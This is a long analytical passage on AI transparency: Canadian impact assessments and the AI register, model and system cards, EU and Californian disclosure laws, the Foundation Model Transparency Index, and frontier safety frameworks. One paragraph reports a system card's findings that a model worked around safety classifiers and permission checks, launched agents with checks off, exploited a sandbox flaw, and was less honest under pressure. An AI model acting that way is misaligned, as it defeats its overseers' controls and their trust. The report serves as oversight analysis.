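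The assessment gave a raw score of 30 and put the model at Level I. The 30 points came from the following answers:

| What the answers were about | Points |
|---|---|
| The data, including personal information, several sources and links to other IT systems | 18 |
| Effects on rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment | 5 |
| The degree of automation, and how reversible and lasting the effects are | 4 |
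| The consequence of not using the system | 2 |
| The type of decision (social assistance) | 1 |

The department rated all five effects as "little to no impact", which is worth one point each. It justified the ratings for rights and dignity with a passage about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload. It used the same two sentences to answer six questions on the form. They explain why the department wants the model but don't address what would happen to a claimant if the model made a mistake.

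The answer on economic interests is more informative. It lists the model's accuracy in identifying claims with no change as 90 per cent, and includes a worst case in which a claimant was owed more but the model marks the claim as unchanged. If the figure means that nine in ten "no change" labels are correct, then 100 of every 1,000 cases closed this way should have led to a higher or lower benefit. The form does not show how many of those people would lose money, or how much.

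Some other answers are hard to reconcile. The department received four risk points because the model connects to other IT systems, but it also received a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system not connected to any other. It classed the model as partial automation that supports an officer, although it planned to close some cases based on the model's prediction, with random manual checks. It also answered that its clients are not particularly vulnerable.

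The model received 29 mitigation points, too few for the deduction. The department had a documented process for testing its data for bias but had not made it public. It had consulted its own lawyers and privacy office but nobody outside the federal government, and it had not done a gender-based analysis of the data. Claimants could challenge decisions, and officers would do the recalculation if a claimant asked about the file. But the department did not have to notify claimants at Level I, so someone who was underpaid might have had no reason to ask.

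Outsiders can find these problems because the department had to publish its answers, which fits Selbst's point that even a dull form leaves a useful record. But they can't easily compare the score with those of other projects. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for another Employment Insurance project show a lower raw score, 27, but a higher impact level, Level II. On the published percentages, 30 points can be Level I only if the maximum was about 120 or more, and 27 points can be Level II only if the maximum was below 108. The two projects must have used different scales, so comparing their raw scores would rank them in the wrong order.

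The deduction applied, for example, in the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* by PSPC, the department that handles federal pay and procurement. The assessment covers a prototype AI assistant meant to help clear a backlog of pay cases. The deduction lowered the raw score from 54 to 46, and the system was at Level II. PSPC also used version 0.10.0, on which 54 points would have been Level II even without the deduction.

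### The visa system and its applicants

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a better-known system to sort applications for visitor visas. It began in 2018 with a pilot on online applications from China, according to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. On 24 January 2022, IRCC (2022) announced that it was extending the system to all applications from outside Canada. IRCC had published the impact assessment three days earlier.

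The system can approve the eligibility of routine applications, such as those from people who have had a Canadian visa in the past ten years. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. The system sorts the remaining applications by complexity and passes them to officers. It never refuses an application or recommends a refusal. The system was rated Level II in the assessment.

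*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, July 2026) compared this assessment with what applicants wrote online. The researchers read the assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, a government research body, and coded how each document covered the department's procedures, its officers' judgment and the algorithm itself. Then, in September 2025, they collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration to Canada. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers studied the three that dealt specifically with visitor visas, which contained about 160 posts, or about 5 per cent of the collection.

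According to the assessment, the algorithm is not difficult to explain, and its rules and analysis can't sway officers because officers don't see them. The peer reviewers praised the use of a decision tree, a model whose steps a person can follow. They also suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

Das and colleagues found that little of this clarity reached applicants. In one forum post, a user described a friend who wanted to change planes in Canada during a layover of about four hours. The friend declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop, but an officer refused the application, partly because the money was insufficient, and the user asked whether this was really not enough. Other users exchanged guesses about bank balances, property and family ties. The researchers call this an epistemic asymmetry, because the department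 can explain its model while applicants have to guess the criteria.

They describe two more asymmetries. The first is jurisdictional. Applicants suspected that their nationality or a US visa would affect their chances, whereas the assessment deals with bias mainly in terms of gender. The second concerns time and relationships. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but IRCC had already refused them once. For people in her position, a later approval can't make up for a delay or a second refusal. IRCC's assessment, however, rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" and treated refusals as reversible.

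The study can't show that the algorithm caused any of this. Applicants rarely know how the system sorted their file, and an officer wrote the letter about the layover. People also go to Reddit when something has gone wrong, and the collection lacked deleted posts. Das and colleagues present the posts as individual accounts and don't claim that they represent applicants in general. They also argue that the system speeds up easy cases and offers little to difficult ones. The system's design makes this plausible, but they did not measure waiting times.

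IRCC therefore has a good answer to concerns about refusals, because its system can only approve eligibility, and officers would turn people down with or without it. The department can also argue, on delays, that officers who spend less time on routine files should have more time for the rest. Figures on waiting times by nationality, before and after January 2022, would show whether that has happened.

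The disagreement is partly about what the department is supposed to rate. In version 0.10.0, the questions are about the impacts of "the decision". If that means the decision to grant or refuse a visa, "little to no impact" looks wrong for a woman who may have to give birth without her parents. IRCC justified its rating by what the algorithm adds to the process, which is sorting applications and approving some of them. Both readings are reasonable, but IRCC's makes almost any supporting tool look harmless. It also leaves out the effect of being sorted into the slower group.

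The National Research Council wrote the peer review in 2018, before the directive existed, and IRCC acknowledges in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) record that the review does not cover everything the directive requires. Das and colleagues also criticise the form because only nine of the 65 risk questions invite a long answer. The government partly addressed this criticism in its June 2025 revision, which added more detailed questions and more space to explain a system's impacts, according to its *Progress on AI in government* page. The extra space will help only if departments write something new in it, which Employment and Social Development Canada did not always do.

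### The federal AI register

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of the AI systems that federal institutions use or are developing. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries the following spring. They counted the answers in fields such as status, users and vendor. One researcher then coded the written descriptions under the same three headings as the visa study and settled doubtful cases with the other three researchers. They did not calculate how often independent coders would have agreed.

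The entries came from 42 organisations, although the government has more than 200. About 44 per cent of the systems were in development and 39 per cent in use. Departments had built 43 per cent themselves and bought 38 per cent from vendors, with Microsoft supplying 46 systems. Nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system uses.

Many entries list faster work and smaller backlogs as expected benefits, but few explain how staff learn to use a system or what they should do when it is wrong. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, compares travellers and goods with its records and flags possible matches. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing on how officers check a flag before they act on it.

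Das and colleagues also found few completed impact assessments among the entries. They cite a separate count by a research centre at Western University, which found public assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated government tools, or about a dozen.

The government can fairly object that these figures don't measure compliance, because the directive doesn't apply to every AI system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits it to systems that make or support administrative decisions, so a program that translates memos needs no assessment. A system that is still in testing doesn't need one either, and this may account for many of the 44 per cent in development. Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many systems the directive covers, and the register fields that Das and colleagues describe do not include that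 information.

Systems meant for government employees, 86 per cent of the total, can still affect the public, so their share does not support the government's case. Officers operate Fuzzy Search, for example, but travellers bear the consequences of a false match. The benefit and visa models are also used internally, yet both needed an assessment.

IRCC has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to summarise visa applications for its officers, but the register does not list it under that name. Immigration lawyers worry that officers rely on its summaries instead of reading the files. IRCC maintains that Chinook is an Excel-based tool, not an AI system, and that it makes no decisions. That may justify leaving it out of a register of AI systems, but Chinook could still need an impact assessment, because the directive applies to any technology that assists an officer's judgment, whether or not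 it is called AI.

The government calls the register a "minimum viable product", an early version for collecting feedback. Officials assembled it from existing material, including published assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, so some of its gaps come from those sources. An improved version is due to replace it. If each entry in that version stated whether the directive applies and linked to the assessment, anyone could count the missing assessments.

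## Public documentation of data, models and developers

A government department that buys an AI system can record only what the supplier tells it, which may explain some of the gaps in Canada's register. The vendor of the CV-ranking program is in the same position if it builds on another company's language model. The vendor needs to know what data the model was trained on, how it performed in tests and what it does badly. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, argues that poor documentation leaves the adopting institution to assess risks that the developer should have assessed.

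### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and which uses suit it. A datasheet for a collection of old CVs might record that they all came from one employer in one city. Datasheets mainly help engineers who are considering whether to train a model on the data, and can't show how the finished model behaves.

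Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed the model card a year later. It was meant to be a short document, a page or two long, with separate test results for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor performance for a minority. A model card helps a customer decide whether a model suits a purpose, but it doesn't describe the rest of the product, such as the cut-off score or the screen the recruiter sees.

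Model cards became common, but developers filled them in unevenly. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, where developers share models. Developers completed the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, although a cautious buyer would probably want to read about limitations first. The team also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none. Adding these cards was moderately associated with more downloads, so a good card may bring a developer some benefit.

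A system card describes a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. Several leading developers publish one with each major release.

### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is about 210 pages. The two products use the same model. Fable is for general use and blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted customers. The card reports tests in seven areas: the severe risks covered by the company's safety policy, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the safety of AI agents, alignment (whether the model behaves as intended), the model's welfare, and capabilities.

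Some of the findings are unflattering. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with the checks turned off. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic also found the model less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". Outsiders could hardly have discovered most of this on their own, and they still have to take much of it on trust because the company ran most of the tests.

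The card covers training data in less than a page. The data were a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic names its web crawler, ClaudeBot, and says it follows websites' instructions on crawling. But the passage does not give the amount of data or the share of each language, or name any dataset. For the earlier Fable 5, the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the corresponding part of the new card under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".

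Safety researchers, governments and rival developers get the most from a document like this. The CV vendor would find about three pages on a standard bias benchmark, but the table of contents lists no test of ranking job applicants. Anthropic can't test every use of a general-purpose model, so it can reasonably leave that test to the vendor, but the vendor could plan it better if it knew what data the model was trained on.

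Other readers may want kinds of transparency that documents cannot provide. In the survey for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), respondents imagined choosing a model for a chatbot and ranked several kinds of transparency. The options included public information on training data, clear statements of what the model should not do, and a model that can cite its sources or express its confidence in an answer. Developers have to build these last abilities into the product.

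Developers can correct a system card after publishing it. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 on 9 June and two days later added a dated list of corrections, including fixes to some figures labelled with the wrong model's name.

### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Models that were already on the market when the duties began a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply, according to ComplianceHub (2026). The Act divides the information among three audiences:

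| Who receives it | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation, including the design, the training process, the data, the computing power and the energy used |
| Companies that build on the model | Its capabilities and limits, acceptable uses, technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data |
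| The public | A summary of the content used for training |

Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but all developers must publish the summary.

The CV vendor therefore learns more than a job applicant but less than a regulator. Developers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice as a way to comply with the Act. The code encourages them to consider publishing more of the documentation, but they can decide not to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the Act requires little public transparency from these developers.

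The public summary follows a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. Developers describe their data by type, such as public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, users' data and synthetic data. They also list the most heavily crawled web domains, normally the top 10 per cent by volume. A newspaper can check whether its site is on that list, but not which articles the developer used.

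The template is much vaguer about size. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. Regulators can ask for the exact figure, but independent researchers can't.

### Telling people about chatbots and AI-made content

Article 50 of the AI Act covers a different kind of disclosure, addressed to whoever is talking to a machine or looking at its output. As Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) reports, most of its duties took effect on 2 August 2026. There are four main ones:

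- Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it.
- Deployers must tell people when they use a system to recognise their emotions or sort them into categories by biometric data.
- Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. They must do the same for AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

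The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began, so companies had little time to study the details. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

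These notices reveal that a system is AI, but not how it works or how well. They also don't reach some of the people with the most at stake. If the supermarket chain interviews an applicant with a chatbot, she must be able to tell that it is one. But if the chain uses software to rank her CV, the chatbot rule doesn't help her, because she never interacts with the software. The Act has a separate duty to inform people about high-risk systems that help make decisions about them, but that duty, like the other high-risk rules, does not apply until December 2027.

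### California's training data law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must address twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that these include where the data came from, when they were collected, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information.

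The bill's sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to compare competing systems. Her argument is stronger for corporate buyers than for individuals, few of whom will choose a chatbot by reading about its datasets. Authors and artists also have an interest in knowing whether the datasets include copyrighted material. How useful the disclosures are depends on what counts as "high-level". A novelist would learn very little from a statement such as "publicly available web data, some of which may be under copyright".

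Elon Musk's xAI sued California three days before AB 2013 took effect. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, property and due process. The legal institute LawAI explains that American law treats an order to publish information, even a list of datasets, as a regulation of speech, and that the case may affect how judges treat other AI transparency laws.

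In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case against it continued. Bernal found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and Loring (2026), a lawyer at Jones Walker, stresses that this did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and in July California's attorney general replied that the law regulates only commercial speech, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). American courts generally let governments require companies to state uncontroversial facts about their products, so this classification could decide the case. The advocacy group CAIDP, in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), expected the appeals court to rule later in 2026. It also notes that xAI claims trade secrecy for material it obtained from others.

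### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores a company

The most detailed measure of what developers make public is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. "Foundation model" means much the same as "general-purpose model". The 2025 edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build each company's flagship model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

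One indicator, "data size", gives a point to developers that disclose how much data they used to build the model. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 1.2 trillion tokens, but a year later it gave no figure for its new model and got no point. A description like the one in the Fable 5.1 card, which lists types of data without an amount, would also earn no point. Only five of the thirteen companies got the point: Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer.

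Wan and colleagues asked each company to submit a report on all 100 indicators. Seven did, and the team searched for public information on the other six with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers then independently scored every indicator. They agreed in 89 per cent of cases and discussed the rest. The companies could respond to their draft scores, and these responses raised the average by almost ten points.

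The final average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic had 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The weakest subjects were these, with the section on acceptable use for comparison:

| Subject | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15 per cent |
| Usage after release | 25 per cent |
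| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26 per cent |
| Impact, including who uses the model and in which products | 29 per cent |
| How the company acquired its data | 31 per cent |
| Acceptable use policy | 69 per cent |

The gaps in documentation of usage and impact make it harder to assess effects on society. For example, estimating how many people could be harmed by a chatbot's bad medical advice requires knowing how many people ask it for medical advice. No company published detailed figures on the use of its flagship model. Anthropic went furthest, with an analysis of a million conversations. IBM and Writer explained that they often can't see how their business customers use their models.

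Ten of the thirteen companies disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of building their models. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. This overlap matters because a model may do well on questions that were in its training data.

A high score is evidence of openness rather than good conduct, because a company can get a point for disclosing a bad practice, and sometimes for explaining that a contract prevents it from answering. Disclosing an organisation chart counts as much as disclosing a list of licensed data sources. IBM's answers closely followed the format of the researchers' examples, so part of its lead may come from filling in the form carefully. Wan and colleagues declare that their Stanford institute has partnerships with IBM and Google, which they say did not affect the results.

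### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is not like for like

The average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents the latest change as a decline, but it also notes that 2025 was the first edition with new indicators. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. In earlier editions, a developer could get a point for a vague description of what its model could do. It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

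The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 with scores between 14 and 32, whereas the five companies that dropped out had averaged just over 60 the year before. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by around six points, from about 55 to about 49, compared with seventeen points overall. Even the comparison among those nine uses different questions for each year.

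The scores also depend on how the team collected information. In 2023 it looked only at what companies had already published. In 2024 every company wrote its own report, and the new facts that many of them revealed account for much of that year's rise. In 2025 the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Some of that gap is due to the method, but companies that refuse to write a report are probably more secretive anyway. The French company Mistral wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18, though it had also replaced its open flagship model with a closed one.

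Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named nobody in 2025. AI21 Labs withdrew its figures for data size, computing power, energy and emissions. Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for its newer model it gave the type of chip and the total hours without the number of chips. These examples show that some developers became more secretive, but not how much more secretive the industry became overall.

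No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December. One would be particularly useful because Wan and colleagues expected the EU's training data summary to raise scores, and they aligned their indicators with its template. They thought the code of practice had come too late to affect the 2025 results.

### Competition, lawsuits and security

Developers give commercial secrecy as their main reason for withholding information. Anthropic used the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argues more specifically that a competitor or attacker could combine details of the computing power, number of parameters, architecture and kinds of data to work out how Google builds its models.

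The argument that disclosure helps rivals is a serious one for exact technical figures, but it applies to the figures in combination. Google could publish one of them and withhold the others, yet it scored zero for basic information about the model. The argument is also weaker for data sources, since the big developers all crawl much of the same public web. A list of licensed or newly commissioned data could help a rival more, because it shows what a developer thought was worth paying for.

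IBM and Writer published their computing power, energy use and costs. IBM reported a total cost of $10 million for a small model, and Writer reported $7 million to $8 million for its own. Disclosure has not put either company out of business, but they have less to hide than a developer at the technical frontier. They also sell to companies, which may insist on knowing what they are buying. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. This fits Fung and colleagues' account of disclosure, in which information has most effect when users can buy from someone else.

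Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data, though developers seldom give this as a reason. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. Silence is therefore sensible for a company, but the risk of lawsuits is a poor reason for lawmakers to allow secrecy, because authors can't enforce their rights without knowing that someone has used their books. Voluntary disclosure works badly here because a company that publishes an honest list may be sued while competitors that disclose less are not. A law that covers all of them removes some of that disadvantage.

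The main security concern about training data is poisoning. An attacker who knows which websites a developer uses could plant text there to corrupt the next model. A detailed, current list of small sources might help such an attacker. A list of the largest domains would help much less, because anyone can guess that developers crawl popular sites, and website owners can already see when crawlers such as ClaudeBot visit. Developers have also discussed security without revealing much. In Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, companies did worst on protecting model weights, but eight of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect them.

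The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for exact computing power and architecture, and the EU's approach of having developers disclose these to regulators in confidence seems reasonable. The case for publication is stronger for the main sources of data, which matter to people outside the industry. It is strongest for the overlap between training data and tests, because a developer could publish the percentage of overlap without naming any sources.

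## Published safety frameworks for the most capable models

A safety framework is the policy behind some of the tests whose results appear in a model's system card. In it, a developer sets out in advance which severe risks it will look for, which results it would consider dangerous and what it would then do. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but California now requires the largest developers to publish one and comply with it.

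### From threshold to safeguard

A typical framework names a capability that would make a model too dangerous to release unprotected, a test for that capability, and the safeguards the developer needs if the model has it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe this as an "if-then" relationship. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level, and a developer that can't provide that protection should pause.

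Meta's framework of April 2026 has a "high" threshold that works in this way, going by the passages in Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026). Suppose Meta has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon:

1. Meta describes the catastrophe and the ways in which someone might use the model to bring it about.
2. It tests the model without safeguards. In one common kind of test, people with little training attempt parts of the task, some with the model and some with only a search engine.
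3. It compares the results with its thresholds. In the framework's first version, a model was "high" risk if it gave "significant uplift", meaning substantial help, towards a catastrophic outcome.
4. If the model is over the threshold, Meta adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks answers about dangerous pathogens, and testers try to get round them.
5. Meta releases the model only if it has "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards withstand such attacks and bring the risk down to "moderate" or lower.

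The steps are clear, but they depend on vague terms such as "significant uplift". If novices complete 30 per cent of the task with the model and 20 per cent without it, an employee of the company that wants to release the model has to decide whether the difference is significant.

A numerical threshold would remove some of this discretion, although it can still be lenient. Until June 2026, xAI's framework allowed a model to be released if it was dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test. The company then replaced the threshold with a general statement about acceptable risk.

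### From the Seoul commitments to law

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The companies also promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. By December 2025, Stelling and colleagues had found frameworks from twelve companies.

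In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sets out the group's principles and does not argue for any particular law. The California State Assembly described an early version of SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations with a "light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill later lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

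New York's law went through a similar change. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating an amendment, which became law in March 2026. The original bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act has no such ban, and most of its text follows California's. Both legislatures state that they intend to create more transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

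Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three states intended their laws as a coordinated set, because the laws share the same scope, definitions and core duties. Other legislatures are considering the same model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, closely tracks the state laws.

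Legislators made publication compulsory but left out the strongest promise from Seoul. Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it sets thresholds and applies safeguards, but need not include a point at which it would stop. Some developers have also loosened their promises to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, and it now promises such delays while it has a significant lead over its competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Both changes are defensible, because a pause by one careful developer may only hand the lead to a careless one. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company measures itself against its competitors, they can all lower their standards together.

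Supporters of the state laws expect the published documents to help governments write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts developers to design their own risk management because they know the technology best, but requires them to disclose the evidence and lets public bodies check it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

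### The publication duties compared

The table sets out the duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The text of the California law comes from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the account of New York's act comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The third column covers the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
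|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | The Act's duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York; universities doing research are exempt | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
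| What they publish | The framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What they may withhold | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Revisions | A review at least once a year; material changes published with a justification within 30 days | The same | An assessment at least every twelve months; updates and a changelog to the AI Office within five business days |
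| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None in the code; under the Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An "operation" is one calculation during training, and the count includes later fine-tuning. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that California took its threshold from an executive order by President Biden that has since been rescinded. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's and doesn't depend on revenue, so it can apply to smaller companies.

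California's SB 53 doesn't require a framework from a developer that has a large enough model but less than $500 million in revenue. Such a developer only has to publish a short report with items such as the release date, languages and intended uses. That duty is weak, because the law's penalties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The developer must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards, so a framework can refer to documents such as ISO/IEC 42001. However, the law sets no minimum content for any topic. The Carnegie report lists the necessary level of detail among the questions California still has to settle.

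A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, which gives it an incentive to keep its commitments vague. If Meta promised to hold back any model that raised novices' success by 10 percentage points, the attorney general could check whether it kept that promise. The promise to hold back a model with "significant uplift" is much harder to enforce, and Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

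The EU code gives regulators more of a developer's safety framework than California requires, but gives the public less. The AI Office receives the framework without redactions, while the public gets a summary at most. In California, developers publish the framework with redactions, and describe and justify each one as far as secrecy allows. They must keep the redacted passages for five years but do not have to send them to the state.

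For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU's 3 per cent fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. New York originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million. But the EU can impose its fine only for a breach of the AI Act, not of the code, which is voluntary. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, so it has to demonstrate compliance in another way.

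New York also requires a large developer to file a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts with a new state office every two years, and to contribute to the office's costs. Operating without a current filing can cost the developer $1,000 a day. More importantly, the office may impose further publication requirements, so it can tighten the rules without a new act. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call such differences "minor but meaningful".

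Illinois also requires developers to publish their safety protocols and risk assessments, according to KPMG (2026), and unlike the other two states, it will require an independent audit. All three states require reports of serious incidents. KPMG suggests that the laws could together become a national standard in practice if Congress does not pass its own law.

A developer can also keep its voluntary policy separate from the framework it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic has its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and, since December 2025, a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. The duty to comply with a published framework presumably applies to the Frontier Compliance Framework, so a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may be no easier to enforce than before. However, SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false statements anywhere about how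 it manages catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they gave every framework a score, with quotations from the framework and their reasoning.

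Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Treating risks | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |
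| Governance | 20 per cent | 75 per cent |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on risks they had already named, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, since most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. For models that might escape human control, the frameworks mostly described research plans instead of safeguards.

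The governance scores are harder to excuse. Setting a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe is a difficult scientific problem, but companies could copy the necessary governance arrangements, such as appointing a risk officer, from a bank. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The low totals depend partly on the choice of benchmark, which comes from a 2025 proposal for AI risk management. Three of the proposal's authors also worked on the scoring, and nobody has shown that a company scoring 80 per cent would be safer than one scoring 30. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that aviation has had decades to develop its practices. They scored what the documents commit companies to do, and a company may do more or less than that. The comparison with other companies' best practices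 is more convincing than the totals, since at least one company has already put each of those practices in writing.

Half of the scores are also out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have issued new versions of their frameworks since the study appeared.

### Measuring unannounced changes

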